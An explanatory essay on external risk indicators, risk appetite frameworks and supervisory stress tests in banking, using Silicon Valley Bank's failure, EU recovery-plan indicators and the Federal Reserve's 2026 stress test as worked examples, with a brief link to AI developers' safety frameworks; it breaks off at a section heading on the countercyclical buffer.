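# External risk indicators in banking and insurance, and what AI developers can take from them

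## What is an external risk indicator, and how does it fit into a firm's risk appetite?

An external risk indicator is a measured quantity outside a firm's control that the firm watches because it affects the firm's risk. The textbook example for banks is unemployment. When it rises, more borrowers miss card and mortgage payments, so lenders follow the monthly figure, and some decide in advance what they will do if it passes a certain level. Banks also watch interest rates, house prices and the solvency of foreign governments. Insurers watch for risks such as more frequent floods, or new industrial chemicals whose harm nobody has yet priced.

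Such figures are easy to collect because most of them are public. It is harder for a firm to decide how much risk it wants, divide that amount among the people who take the risk, and agree who must be told when a figure reaches a worrying level. Banks and insurers use the same terms for these tasks.

### Capacity, appetite and limits

The usual definitions come from *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013) by the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 governments set up in 2009 to coordinate financial regulation. The Board wrote the principles partly because banks and their supervisors were using the same words to mean different things. They are aimed mainly at the largest banks but also apply to insurers and securities firms.

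Risk capacity is the most risk a firm could take on with its current resources before it broke a constraint. The main constraints are legal minimums for capital (the owners' money, which absorbs losses) and for liquidity (cash, and assets the firm can quickly turn into cash). The firm's systems and expertise are also constraints, as are its duties to depositors, policyholders and other customers. Risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk the firm decides to accept within that capacity to carry out its business plan. Risk limits divide the appetite into numbers for particular business lines, legal entities and types of risk. The risk profile is the risk the firm actually carries at a given moment.

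Suppose a bank has $10 billion of capital and a legal minimum of $7 billion. It can lose $3 billion before it breaks the rules, so its risk capacity is roughly $3 billion. Its directors decide that a severe recession should cost it no more than $1.5 billion, which is its risk appetite. Management allots $600 million of this to credit cards, $500 million to commercial property and the rest to everything else. If this month's estimate of card losses in such a recession is $650 million, the card business is over its limit, even though the bank as a whole may be within its appetite and far below its capacity. The gaps between limit, appetite and capacity are meant to give people time to react.

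External events can change these numbers even when the firm does nothing. If unemployment jumps, the same card loans carry larger expected losses, so the profile rises. If those losses then occur, they reduce the firm's capital, so its capacity falls too. This is one reason the Financial Stability Board wants limits that a firm can measure and check regularly. Without them, changing market conditions can push the firm past its capacity before anyone notices. The Board also wants firms to base their limits on their own circumstances, rather than simply copy their peers or the regulatory minimum.

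A limit only works on something the firm can change. A bank can cap its card lending but not unemployment, so it needs two more terms for outside quantities. Risk departments use both terms every day, though the principles use them loosely or leave them undefined. A key risk indicator is a measure, internal or external, that a firm has chosen to signal that some risk is rising. A threshold is the value of that measure at which the firm has agreed to respond. For example, a bank might set a rule that if unemployment passes 6 percent, its credit committee will meet within a week and review the limit on new card lending. In practice, many of the problems arise in linking the outside measure to the bank's response.

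Escalation is the agreed step of reporting a crossed threshold or broken limit to someone with the authority to act. Under the 2013 principles, heads of business lines report breaches to the chief risk officer, the executive who monitors risk independently of the people who earn money by taking it. The chief risk officer must promptly tell the chief executive and the board of directors about any material breach that could push the firm past its risk appetite. The chief executive sets the policy for telling the supervisor (the public authority that oversees the firm) about serious breaches, and internal audit checks whether people are finding and reporting breaches. The directors must make sure someone takes appropriate action. The principles set no deadline in days and leave the firm to decide what action is appropriate.

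### Internal and external, leading and lagging

Internal indicators describe the firm, such as failed payments, staff turnover on a trading desk, or the share of loans in arrears. The firm's decisions affect these, so it can often tell from a bad reading what to fix. External indicators describe conditions outside the firm, and the firm can respond only by changing its exposure to them. Many of the most useful measures combine the two. A bank's sensitivity to interest rates, for example, depends on which bonds it chose to buy and on how rates then move.

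A leading indicator moves before losses and a lagging one moves after them, so the label depends on which losses the firm is tracking. Economists usually class unemployment as a lagging indicator of the business cycle, because employers lay people off after sales have dropped. For a card lender, unemployment is a leading indicator, because people tend to miss payments some months after losing a job. The share of loans in arrears lags badly for the same lender, because by then it has already lent the money. Market prices tend to move earlier than any of these and to raise more false alarms.

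### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology start-ups, failed on March 10, 2023. For years, its staff had reported breaches of the limit on a relevant risk indicator, but the bank did not change its holdings until it was too late. Its failure is a good modern example of why firms use terms like "risk indicator" and "risk appetite".

Silicon Valley Bank's trouble began between 2019 and 2021, when it tripled in size as its customers deposited large sums they had raised from venture capital investors. The Federal Reserve, the bank's main federal supervisor, traces what happened to the deposits in *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, a chapter of the review it published in April 2023. The bank put most of the money into long-dated bonds with government backing, and by the end of 2022 securities made up 55 percent of its assets, against 25 percent at comparable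 banks. Such bonds carry almost no risk of default, but they do carry interest rate risk. A bond that pays a fixed 1.5 percent loses value once new bonds pay 4 percent.

Banks commonly measure that risk in two ways. Net interest income at risk estimates how far the bank's interest earnings, less the interest it pays out, would change over about a year if rates moved by a set amount. Economic value of equity (EVE) looks further ahead. An analyst adds up the present value of all the cash the assets will bring in and subtracts the present value of everything the bank will pay out on its deposits and debts:

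$$\text{EVE} = PV(\text{assets}) - PV(\text{liabilities})$$

The analyst then repeats the calculation with interest rates, say, one percentage point higher. The change in EVE is the bank's sensitivity to rates, and the bank sets a limit on how large a fall it will tolerate. For Silicon Valley Bank, interest rates were the external factor, and the sensitivity of its EVE to them was the key risk indicator.

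Current accounts have no maturity date, so the liability side of the calculation depends on an assumption about how long customers will leave their money in them. Duration is roughly the percentage by which a value falls when rates rise by one point. Suppose a bank has assets worth 100 with a duration of four years, and deposits worth 90 with an assumed duration of two. A one-point rise reduces the value of the assets by 4 and the deposits by 1.8, so the bank's equity value falls by 2.2, or 22 percent of its original value of 10. If the deposits are instead assumed to have a duration of three years, their value falls by 2.7 and equity value falls by 1.3, or 13 percent. With a limit of 15 percent, the new assumption would remove the breach even though the bank still holds the same bonds.

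In April 2022, Silicon Valley Bank brought its economic value of equity (EVE) measure back within limits by lengthening the assumed duration of its deposits. The bank had exceeded its long-term interest rate limits on and off since 2017, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's review. One of the bank's own charts shows the EVE measure over its limits for most of the time between September 2020 and October 2022. According to the review's chapter *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, management based the change on a study by a consultant and the bank's own staff. The reviewers thought the study was poorly supported because many of the deposits were new, there was little history to go on, and deposits tend to leave sooner when rates rise fast. The measure went over its limit again later in 2022.

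Early in 2022 the yield curve was inverting, which means that short-term interest rates were rising above long-term ones. Investors often read this as a sign of a coming recession, after which rates would fall, so management tried to protect the bank's income against falling rates. From March 2022 it removed hedges (contracts that would have gained as rates rose), and by July it had removed the last of the ones that protected interest income. The bank was therefore acting on a respected external indicator, but the action happened to favour short-run profit and went against an internal measure that had been over its limit for most of two years.

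Rates rose instead. According to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), the policy rate went from 0.25 percent in March 2022 to 4.5 percent in December. Over that year, the paper loss on the bonds the bank intended to hold to maturity grew from about $1.3 billion to about $15.2 billion. Accounting rules let a bank leave such losses out of its reported capital, which was $15.5 billion at Silicon Valley Bank. On the usual regulatory capital ratio, the bank looked safer than its peers, at 12 percent against their 10. As a rough check on the loss, the bonds came to around $90 billion and had a duration of 6.2 years, so each percentage-point rise in long-term yields cost roughly $5.6 billion. The loss was no larger because long-term yields rose much less than the policy rate.

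Nobody acted on the breaches partly because the EVE limit was not in the directors' risk appetite statement. The statement included only the income measure, and only for a scenario in which rates fell gradually by one point over twelve months, so it set no limit for rising rates. The directors' risk committee received reports of the EVE breaches, but the Federal Reserve found no evidence that the full board heard of them. The bank's policy also had no rule for reporting prolonged breaches. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174*, the bank had no permanent chief risk officer, the post at the centre of the escalation chain, from April 2022 to January 2023. Senior managers' pay depended on short-term earnings and equity returns, with no measure of risk.

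Supervisors also saw evidence of the breaches in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but mostly passed on their concerns as written advice or spoken remarks, which carry less force than a formal finding. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* chapter quotes an internal report for the last quarter of 2021 showing that the bank was already over its EVE limits. In June 2022 another internal report listed it among the banks with the largest paper losses relative to their capital. Supervisors nonetheless postponed a dedicated examination of its interest rate risk to the third quarter of 2023. They issued a formal finding in November 2022, after the bank's interest income had begun to fall while its model still projected a rise. They had planned an accompanying rating downgrade but had not issued it when the bank failed.

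Officials still disagree about this part of the story. In September 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, announced the first results of an independent review she had called for in 2023 (Bowman, 2026, *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*). The preliminary document, by the firm Starling Trust Sciences, assesses the conclusions of three earlier government reviews, according to *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026). In Bowman's reading, supervisors knew of the main weaknesses at least nine months before the failure and did not act properly on them, as *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported in October. By the end of November she was citing the review in testimony on restructuring the Federal Reserve's oversight, according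 to *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (EconoTimes, 2026).

On March 8, 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2.25 billion from investors. The same day Silvergate, another troubled bank, announced that it would wind itself down. About 94 percent of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were uninsured, and its customers were start-ups and venture investors who knew one another and talked on social media. On March 9 they withdrew more than $40 billion. By comparison, the Federal Reserve cites estimates that Washington Mutual lost $19 billion over 16 days in 2008. Silicon Valley Bank's management expected another $100 billion to go the next day, which would have brought the total to roughly 85 percent of all deposits, but California's regulator closed the bank that morning.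 The official estimate of the cost to the federal deposit insurance fund was $20 billion at first and later about $16.1 billion.

Obeying the EVE limit would almost certainly have reduced the bank's losses, since the bank would have had to hold shorter bonds or keep its hedges. It might not have saved the bank, because depositors could still have withdrawn their money within two days. The bank also exceeded the limit on and off for five years while reporting record profits. People stop treating a limit as a warning when that happens, and by 2022 the EVE limit had probably lost most of its influence inside the bank, even though the measure behind it was right.

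### Compulsory indicators in the European Union

Silicon Valley Bank's management and directors chose what to watch and how much it mattered, but European Union law gives banks less discretion. The directive on bank recovery and resolution (2014) requires each bank to keep a recovery plan that sets out how it would restore its own finances in a crisis. The plan must include indicators that mark the points at which the bank will consider acting. The details are in the European Banking Authority's *Guidelines on recovery plan indicators under Article 9 of Directive 2014/59/EU* (2021), which replaced a 2015 version and have applied since February 2022. Such guidelines are slightly softer than law, since banks must make every effort to comply and national supervisors must either comply or explain why they do not.

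Every bank must include indicators of capital, liquidity, profitability and asset quality, all of which are mainly internal. It must also include two categories of external indicator, unless it convinces its supervisor that they are irrelevant to its size, structure or business.

| Category | On the minimum list | Further examples the authority gives |
|---|---|---|
| Market-based | Rating downgrade, or rating under negative review; the bank's credit default swap spread; change in its share price | Price-to-book ratio; threat or serious damage to its reputation |
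| Macroeconomic | Change in GDP; credit default swap spreads of governments | Government rating downgrade, or rating under negative review; unemployment rate |

A credit default swap is a contract that pays out if a borrower defaults, so its price, the spread, rises as investors grow more worried about that borrower. A bank that leaves out an item on the minimum list should, where possible, replace it with a more relevant one from the same category. The market-based measures are only partly external, because although the bank does not set its share price, the price largely reflects other people's opinion of the bank itself. The macroeconomic measures are fully external, and the authority wants them to be specific to the countries and sectors (such as shipping or real estate) where the bank does business.

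The bank sets graded levels for each quantitative indicator, like a traffic light, so that its directors know a threshold is approaching before the bank reaches it. The authority also tells banks to set thresholds that trigger early and, above all, to keep them above the legal minimums. A liquidity ratio with a minimum of 100 percent needs a threshold above 100 percent, and a capital threshold should normally sit above the capital buffers, the loss-absorbing funds that banks hold on top of the minimum requirement. A bank whose rescue options are few or slow should set its thresholds more cautiously. If no single level of an indicator clearly means trouble, the bank should consider tracking how fast the indicator is changing.

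When an indicator crosses its threshold, a fixed sequence begins:

1. Within one business day, the bank alerts its management body.
2. Within one further business day, it notifies the supervisor.
3. The management body assesses the situation, decides whether to take recovery measures, and promptly tells the supervisor what it has decided.
4. If it acts, it sends the supervisor an action plan with a timetable. If it does not, it has to give its reasons, and where appropriate show how the indicator can recover without special measures.

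None of these steps forces the bank to cut its exposure or raise money. The authority designed the process this way because an indicator sometimes crosses its threshold when little is wrong with the bank. The bank may do nothing, but it has to make that decision deliberately and defend it to an outsider.

The European Banking Authority revised the guidelines because it found that indicators often went off too late or weren't forward-looking, and that banks often set thresholds too close to the legal minimums. It based these conclusions on a 2020 survey of supervisors about how the indicators had performed in the Covid-19 outbreak and in earlier crises at single banks. Under the revised guidelines, banks may not automatically lower their thresholds when supervisors temporarily relax requirements in a general crisis, and any recalibration needs the supervisor's agreement.

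Silicon Valley Bank was American and never subject to these rules, but its record is a rough test of the external indicators on the list. The rating indicator would have given no useful warning, because the agencies kept the bank's ratings stable from 2015 until March 2023. The share price would have done better. It peaked in November 2021 and fell through 2022, but technology activity was slowing at the same time, so management could easily have blamed the sector. GDP and government credit spreads had little to do with the bank's problem, and interest rates, which were central to it, are not on the minimum list. The guidelines do require a bank to identify its own key vulnerabilities, and a diligent supervisor might have insisted on a measure of interest rates or venture capital deals. But someone would have had to notice the vulnerability first, and a list that applies to every bank can't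 identify the vulnerabilities of a particular one.

The deadlines would have helped during Silicon Valley Bank's years of breaches but hardly at all during the run. Two business days to tell the directors and then the supervisor is quick for a slow deterioration, but the bank lasted only that long after its announcement. The control on recalibration covers thresholds, whereas the bank left its limits unchanged and altered an assumption inside the model. A European supervisor might have caught that, depending on how closely it looked at the model.

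Regulators once tried a more ambitious use of outside conditions, which was to feed them directly into the capital a bank had to hold. In 2004 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and supervisors agree international capital standards, allowed banks to use their own models to set capital for operational risk, meaning losses from failed processes, people or systems or from outside events. The models had to combine the bank's own past losses, losses at other banks, scenarios, and "business environment and internal control factors", such as growth in transaction volumes or the complexity of the business. The Committee hoped these factors would make the models forward-looking, and it asked banks to justify each one as a real driver of risk and to check the results against actual losses. This was difficult because serious operational losses are rare. Banks had little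 evidence of how much a given change in their environment should add to their capital, so they relied largely on judgement. In December 2017 the Committee replaced the models with a standard formula based on a bank's income and past losses. It said that capital had proved too small for the losses some banks suffered, and that the kinds of losses involved, such as those from misconduct, had shown how hard it was to model this risk internally. In 2016 it had also complained that the models were too complex and that one bank's results could not be compared with another's. The Committee did not single out the business environment factors for blame, but they were dropped along with the models, and the new formula takes no direct account of outside conditions.

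Frontier developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability, now face similar questions. Most of them publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what safeguards those capabilities trigger. Three outside factors can change a developer's risk while its own models stay the same: the spread of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify; the activity of hostile users and states; and changes in regulation.

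## How do bank stress tests turn the state of the economy into capital?

A bank can commit to act when unemployment crosses a threshold, but it still needs to estimate how much it would lose. In a stress test, analysts describe a bad economic scenario, estimate the bank's losses in it, and calculate how much capital would remain. In the United States, the Federal Reserve runs such a test on the largest banks every year, and the result normally determines how much capital each must hold.

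American regulators first ran large-scale stress tests in 2009, during the financial crisis, when they tested 19 banks and told ten to raise a combined $75 billion. Congress required the test by law in 2010, and in 2020 the Federal Reserve tied the results directly to capital requirements. The test covers banking groups with $100 billion or more of assets. The smaller ones generally take part every other year, so the number tested varies, from 22 in 2025 to 32 in 2026.

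The main measure is the common equity tier 1 ratio, called the capital ratio here. It is the bank's most reliable capital, mainly shareholders' money and retained profits, divided by its risk-weighted assets, a total that gives risky loans more weight than safe ones. The legal minimum is 4.5 percent.

### The two scenarios

Each year's test starts with two scenarios, which the Federal Reserve publishes as quarter-by-quarter paths for 28 variables. Sixteen describe the United States: unemployment, output, incomes and consumer prices, the prices of houses, commercial property and shares, stock market volatility, and six interest rates. The other twelve are output growth, inflation and the dollar exchange rate for the euro area, Britain, Japan and developing Asia. All the banks are tested on the same paths, so outsiders can compare the results. AI developers have no common scenario of this kind.

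The baseline scenario stays close to the average of private forecasters' projections. In the Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios*, baseline unemployment rises to 4.6 percent and then falls to 4.2 percent by early 2029. The severely adverse scenario is a deep worldwide recession that begins when investors suddenly turn away from risky assets. Share prices fall 58 percent within three quarters, and unemployment climbs from 4.5 percent at the end of 2025 to 10 percent in the third quarter of 2027.

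| | 2025 test | 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | up 5.9 points to 10% | up 5.5 points to 10% |
| Output (real GDP), peak to trough | down 7.8% | down 4.6% |
| House prices | down 33% | down 30% |
| Commercial property prices | down 30% | down 39% |
| Share prices | down 50% | down 58% |
| Ten-year government bond yield | down 3.3 points to 1.0% | down 1.8 points to 2.3% |
| Extra yield on medium-grade corporate bonds | up 3.9 points to 5.0 points | up 4.7 points to 5.7 points |
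| Banks tested | 22 | 32 |
| Fall in the banks' combined capital ratio | 1.8 points | 1.6 points |

The Federal Reserve picks the recession's numbers, including the 10 percent, for their severity, because it wants to know whether banks could still lend if something this bad happened. It attaches no probability to the recession, and neither scenario is a forecast.

The designers set the path of unemployment first and build the others around it, because most measures of economic activity move together in a recession. A small model of the economy then fills in several of the remaining paths. Okun's law, the observed link between unemployment and output, gives the fall in GDP. The Phillips curve, which links unemployment to inflation, gives the path of prices, and a formula for how central banks usually respond to unemployment and inflation gives the short-term interest rate. The 2026 test used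 a new version of this model. This seems to be the main reason output falls by 4.6 percent, compared with 7.8 percent in the previous test, even though unemployment peaks at the same level. The Federal Reserve also cites different starting conditions.

### From a recession to a capital requirement

The Federal Reserve runs its own models on detailed data that the banks submit, so a bank cannot improve its result by using a more flattering model of its own. For most loans the calculation multiplies three quantities:

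$$\text{loss} = \text{probability of default} \times \text{share lost on default} \times \text{amount owed}$$

The scenario changes the first two. Higher unemployment makes more card holders default, and lower property prices mean the bank recovers less when it seizes a building. Other models project the bank's income, mainly the interest it earns minus the interest it pays, along with its fees and running costs. The bonds it holds gain or lose value as interest rates move. Eight banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs, also face a sudden market shock to their trading positions and the failure of their largest trading counterparty. Bank of New York Mellon and State Street face the counterparty failure but not the market shock.

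Adding all this up gives a capital ratio for each of nine quarters. The lowest one sets the stress capital buffer, which sits on top of the legal minimum. The formula is in the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025):

$$\text{buffer} = (\text{starting ratio} - \text{lowest ratio}) + \text{four quarters of planned dividends}$$

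Dividends enter as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, and the buffer can never be smaller than 2.5 percent.

A hypothetical bank has $100 billion of loans, $100 billion of risk-weighted assets and $12 billion of capital, so its capital ratio is 12 percent. Its losses in the severe scenario might look like this.

| Loans | Amount | Share that defaults | Share lost on default | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
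| Credit cards | $20 billion | 20% | 90% | $3.6 billion |
| Commercial property | $30 billion | 15% | 40% | $1.8 billion |
| Mortgages | $50 billion | 4% | 25% | $0.5 billion |
| Total | $100 billion | | | $5.9 billion |

Suppose the bank earns $3.9 billion after running costs over the same period. Ignoring tax, it loses $2 billion, and its ratio falls from 12 to 10 percent. It plans to pay $0.7 billion in dividends over the next year. Its buffer is the 2.0-point fall plus 0.7 points for dividends, or 2.7 percent, which brings its total requirement to 4.5 plus 2.7, or 7.2 percent. If its ratio dropped below that, the rules would automatically restrict its dividends, share buybacks and bonuses. The very largest banks must add a surcharge for the damage their failure would do, and regulators can switch on a countercyclical buffer that applies to many banks at once.

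Now suppose the bank moves $10 billion from mortgages into credit cards. Its projected losses rise by $1.7 billion and its buffer rises from 2.7 to 4.4 percent, before counting the extra interest from cards. The directors can see that every $1 billion of card lending would cost them about $180 million in a severe recession, which they couldn't learn from an unemployment threshold alone, and they can set the card limit accordingly.

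In June, the Federal Reserve (2026) reported that the 32 banks would lose nearly $708 billion in the severe scenario. Their combined capital ratio would fall from 12.8 percent to a low of 11.2 percent and then recover to 12.7 percent by early 2028, and every bank would stay above the minimum throughout. Projected loan losses were larger than in the previous year's test, partly because lending had grown by around 10 percent in 2025, mostly in credit cards and loans to businesses. Higher projected interest income more than made up for the increase.

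### How the Federal Reserve chooses the severity

The rule for unemployment dates from a policy statement on scenario design that the Federal Reserve issued in 2013 and updated in 2019. Unemployment normally rises by three to five percentage points over six to eight quarters. If that would leave it below 10 percent, it rises to at least 10 percent instead. With $u_0$ as the starting rate, the smallest permitted rise is therefore

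$$\text{rise} = \max(\Delta,\ 10 - u_0), \qquad 3 \le \Delta \le 5$$

Unemployment was 4.5 percent at the end of 2025. A five-point rise would have brought it to only 9.5 percent, so the 10 percent floor applied and the rise in the stress test scenario was 5.5 points. A year earlier, the starting rate was 4.1 percent and the rise was 5.9 points. If the starting rate were 8 percent, the rise would be between three and five points.

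By design, the shock is therefore largest when the economy is strongest. In a boom, borrowers pay on time and banks' recent records look excellent. If the scenario added the same shock every year, projected losses would tend to be lowest at the top of the boom, capital requirements would fall, and banks could lend even more. After a crash, requirements would rise just when capital was scarce, and banks would cut lending and deepen the recession. Economists call such effects procyclical. For the same reason, the scenario assumes that house prices fall further when they are high relative to incomes, and that share prices fall further after a strong year. Share prices rose 16 percent in 2025, so the assumed fall increased from 50 to 58 percent.

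For several other variables, the Federal Reserve chooses a value from a range, such as the proposed 30 to 45 percent for the fall in commercial property prices. For 2026 it set most of these values near the upper third of their ranges. According to *Final notice adopting the final 2026 stress test scenarios* (Aiken, Williams and colleagues, 2026), one commenter found the paths for commercial property, corporate bonds and market volatility too severe. Another feared that more detailed guides would make the scenarios repetitive and tied to history, and so less likely to catch a risk that nobody had yet noticed. The Federal Reserve's staff kept the severity as it was. They also defended keeping the scenarios steady, because this makes the test more predictable from year to year and puts less weight on whatever danger happens to be prominent.

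The recent results suggest that the rule offsets only part of the cycle. The banks' combined capital ratio fell 2.8 points in the 2024 test, the largest fall in seven years according to S&P Global (2026). The fall shrank to 1.8 points in 2025 and 1.6 in 2026, while share prices rose about 41 percent over two years. A test that offset the boom should have shown larger falls as prices rose. The Federal Reserve (2025) attributed part of the 2025 change to unintended volatility in its models. The explanation for the 2026 result is more troubling. The models project stronger income in the simulated recession for banks whose interest income has been strong lately, so good times make the test easier to pass. Some of the change may also come from testing a different set of banks each year.

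### Why the buffers are frozen until 2027

The June 2026 results did not change any bank's capital requirement. On February 4, when it finalised the scenarios, the Federal Reserve (2026) voted to keep every buffer at its existing level until 2027 because it had just put its models out for public comment and wanted to calculate new buffers with models that reflected the comments. The current requirements are largely those that the Federal Reserve (2025) announced in August 2025 and brought into force that October.

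Banks had pushed for years for a more transparent stress test and more say in it, and their trade groups sued the Federal Reserve over both in December 2024, shortly after it had promised changes. In October 2025 the Fed proposed publishing its models and scenarios for public comment every year.

Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor and former vice chair for supervision, voted against the freeze. Barr (2026) argued that it kept buffers at outdated levels and that the Fed should have set them from the 2026 test, which used current information about each bank. He had opposed the comment process from the start because he expected it to make the tests stagnate, and he saw the freeze as a sign that this was already happening.

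Another governor, Lisa Cook, saw one advantage in the freeze, according to *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*. With their buffers frozen, banks had little to gain from rearranging their balance sheets to suit a scenario published early. The Federal Reserve released its proposed 2026 scenarios on October 24, 2025, but tested the banks' loans as they stood on December 31. In the ten weeks between, a bank could have sold whatever the scenario would hit hardest, then bought it back in January. For later years, the staff suggested in the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (2025) that balance sheets be tested as of September 30, before the scenario came out.

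The Fed's governors finalized the reforms on September 30, 2026, by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Each year, the public will be able to comment on the scenarios and on major model changes. From 2028, each bank's buffer will be based on the average of its two latest test results. The invented bank that moved into credit cards would see its buffer rise from 2.7 percent to about 3.6 percent in the first year, instead of to 4.4 percent. Averaging makes capital planning easier, but the requirement takes longer to reflect a change in risk. Juan Matias De Lucchi makes this point in the subtitle of *Smoothing the Stress Test* (Levy Economics Institute, 2026), which says that averaging reduces the volatility of capital requirements, "not fragility".

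The Federal Reserve expects averaging and the other changes to halve the yearly swings in requirements without materially changing their overall level, according to *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (Bao, 2026), a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Barr, who cast the only vote against, warned that the changes would weaken the test and so make banks less resilient. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the campaign group Better Markets, wants supervisors to stop setting capital with the test and instead use it as a flexible tool for finding weaknesses and challenging banks' assumptions.

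### Starting from failure

Every test described so far starts with a scenario and estimates the resulting loss. In a reverse stress test, the bank first defines its own failure, for example as the point where its capital falls below the legal minimum or its customers stop trusting it with their money, and then looks for events that could cause that failure. The Basel Committee recommended the method in 2009, and Britain's financial regulator made it compulsory for many firms soon afterwards. The European Banking Authority's 2018 guidelines on stress testing also require it.

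The invented bank could be said to fail when its capital ratio falls to 4.5 percent, which would take a loss of $7.5 billion. Since it also has $3.9 billion of income, it could absorb $11.4 billion of loan losses before reaching that point, nearly twice the figure in the severe scenario. If the additional losses came only from commercial property, those loans would have to lose about $7.3 billion, or 24 percent of their value. That would happen if, for example, 40 percent of the borrowers defaulted and the bank lost 60 percent on each of their loans. This may be far-fetched for a bank that lends across the whole country, but if most of the loans are on offices in one city, the directors should probably worry.

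The exercise can also reveal dangers that the recession scenario misses. Suppose the same bank also owns $40 billion of government bonds, which add nothing to its risk-weighted assets and lose 6 percent of their value for each percentage point that interest rates rise. If rates rose by just over three points and depositors then withdrew enough money to force a sale, the bank would lose $7.5 billion even if no borrower defaulted. Silicon Valley Bank failed in roughly this way. The severely adverse scenario can't show such a loss because interest rates fall in it, so the bonds gain value.

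A practical weakness of reverse testing is that many combinations of events lead to the same loss, so the analyst has to choose which ones to take seriously. Managers who dislike the answer can choose a cause so extreme, such as a war or the collapse of the financial system, that nobody expects them to prepare for it. The method is better for starting a debate about the bank's weak points than for setting a capital requirement, because it doesn't produce a single number that a regulator could compare across banks.

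### The test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed

Before 2009 the United States had already tried using a stress test to set capital for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee investors against default. Congress ordered the test in 1992, and the companies' regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, began enforcing it in 2002. The companies had to hold enough capital to survive ten years of heavy mortgage defaults combined with a large move in interest rates, plus 30 percent more for management and operational failures. The default rates came from one of the worst regional episodes on record, loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984, before the oil slump there.

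The regulator still classed Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as adequately capitalised months before the government took control of them in September 2008. By 2012 the Treasury had put in about $187.5 billion to keep them solvent, roughly twice the capital they had reported in mid-2008.

In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen, economists at the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Boston, looked for the cause by studying the equations that predicted how many fixed-rate mortgages would default or be repaid early. They compared the predictions with what happened to loans in the housing bust. They found that the regulator had estimated the equations on loans from before the housing boom and never updated them while the test was in force, even though lending standards changed. The regulator had also assumed too mild a fall in house prices.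 Either fault alone led to a large underestimate of losses and of the capital the companies needed.

The Federal Reserve's current test is better in both respects. The Fed revises its models and publishes a new scenario every year, and the 2026 scenario assumed a 30 percent fall in house prices, more than the national fall of roughly a quarter after 2006. The banking trade groups also argue that public scrutiny makes the test more accurate, and outsiders might well have noticed outdated equations.

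But the old regulator had written its whole test into a regulation, including the equations, so it could not change them without formally amending the rule. In its 2025 proposal, the Federal Reserve asked the public whether it should write its own models into its regulations too. If it did, the old regulator's test would be a precedent for Barr's fear of stagnation. It is only one test of two companies, though, and we can't tell from it whether the formal process or plain neglect kept the regulator from updating the test.

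### Do stress tests warn of a crisis?

Around 2000, the International Monetary Fund and many central banks began running macro stress tests, which apply a scenario to a country's whole banking system. They hoped to find growing weaknesses in time to fix them. Claudio Borio, Mathias Drehmann and Kostas Tsatsaronis of the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, wrote in *Stress-testing macro stress testing* (2012) that they knew of no macro stress test that had spotted the weaknesses before the crisis of 2007 to 2009. For example, the International Monetary Fund reported in August 2008 that stress tests suggested Iceland's banking system was resilient. The country's three largest banks collapsed that October.

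Their explanation is that a financial system looks strongest just before it breaks. In a boom, asset prices are high, defaults are few and profits are good, and the models use these numbers. The models also tend to scale losses in proportion to the shock, but in a real crisis a modest shock can do enormous damage because banks sell the same assets at once, stop lending to one another and push the economy down further. In an earlier exercise with similar results, Drehmann and Rodrigo Alfaro (2009) built simple stress scenarios for past banking crises from data available beforehand, and found that output often fell further in the real crises than in the scenarios.

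Borio and his colleagues concluded that macro stress tests are poor early warning devices and may do harm in calm times by reassuring people. They thought the tests were better suited to managing a crisis that has already begun, when nobody needs convincing that the scenario is plausible. The American test of 2009 fits this view, since regulators told investors how much capital each bank lacked and the government stood ready to supply it. European regulators had less success in July 2010, when they failed only seven of the 91 banks they tested. The two largest Irish banks passed, but in November Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks.

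Defenders of annual testing can reply that a test can prepare banks for a crisis without predicting it. The rule that makes the scenario harsher in good times partly addresses the problem of deceptive booms, although the recent income projections show that a boom can still affect the results. The stronger reply is that the tested banks now have more common equity, which absorbs losses from any cause. By the Federal Reserve's figures, they have added over $1 trillion of it since 2009 and more than doubled their capital ratios.

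The pandemic has been the best test of this argument so far. In April 2020 American unemployment reached 14.8 percent, higher than in any of the Federal Reserve's scenarios, and it rose that far in two months instead of the usual six to eight quarters. The large banks stayed solvent. But the government was also sending enormous sums to households and businesses, which kept many borrowers from defaulting, so it is hard to know how much the banks' capital helped.

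## Can one economic indicator set a safety buffer by formula?

Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) economists who doubted that macro stress tests could warn of a crisis, thought rapid growth in debt was a better warning sign. In a boom, households and companies take on debt faster than the economy grows, and public statistics show this years before the losses arrive. In December 2010 the Basel Committee used that observation to build a formula linking a country's debt to the countercyclical capital buffer, an extra layer of capital that a national regulator can require of every bank lending in its country. No other banking rule ties an external indicator so directly to a firm's own safety margin.

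### How the buffer works

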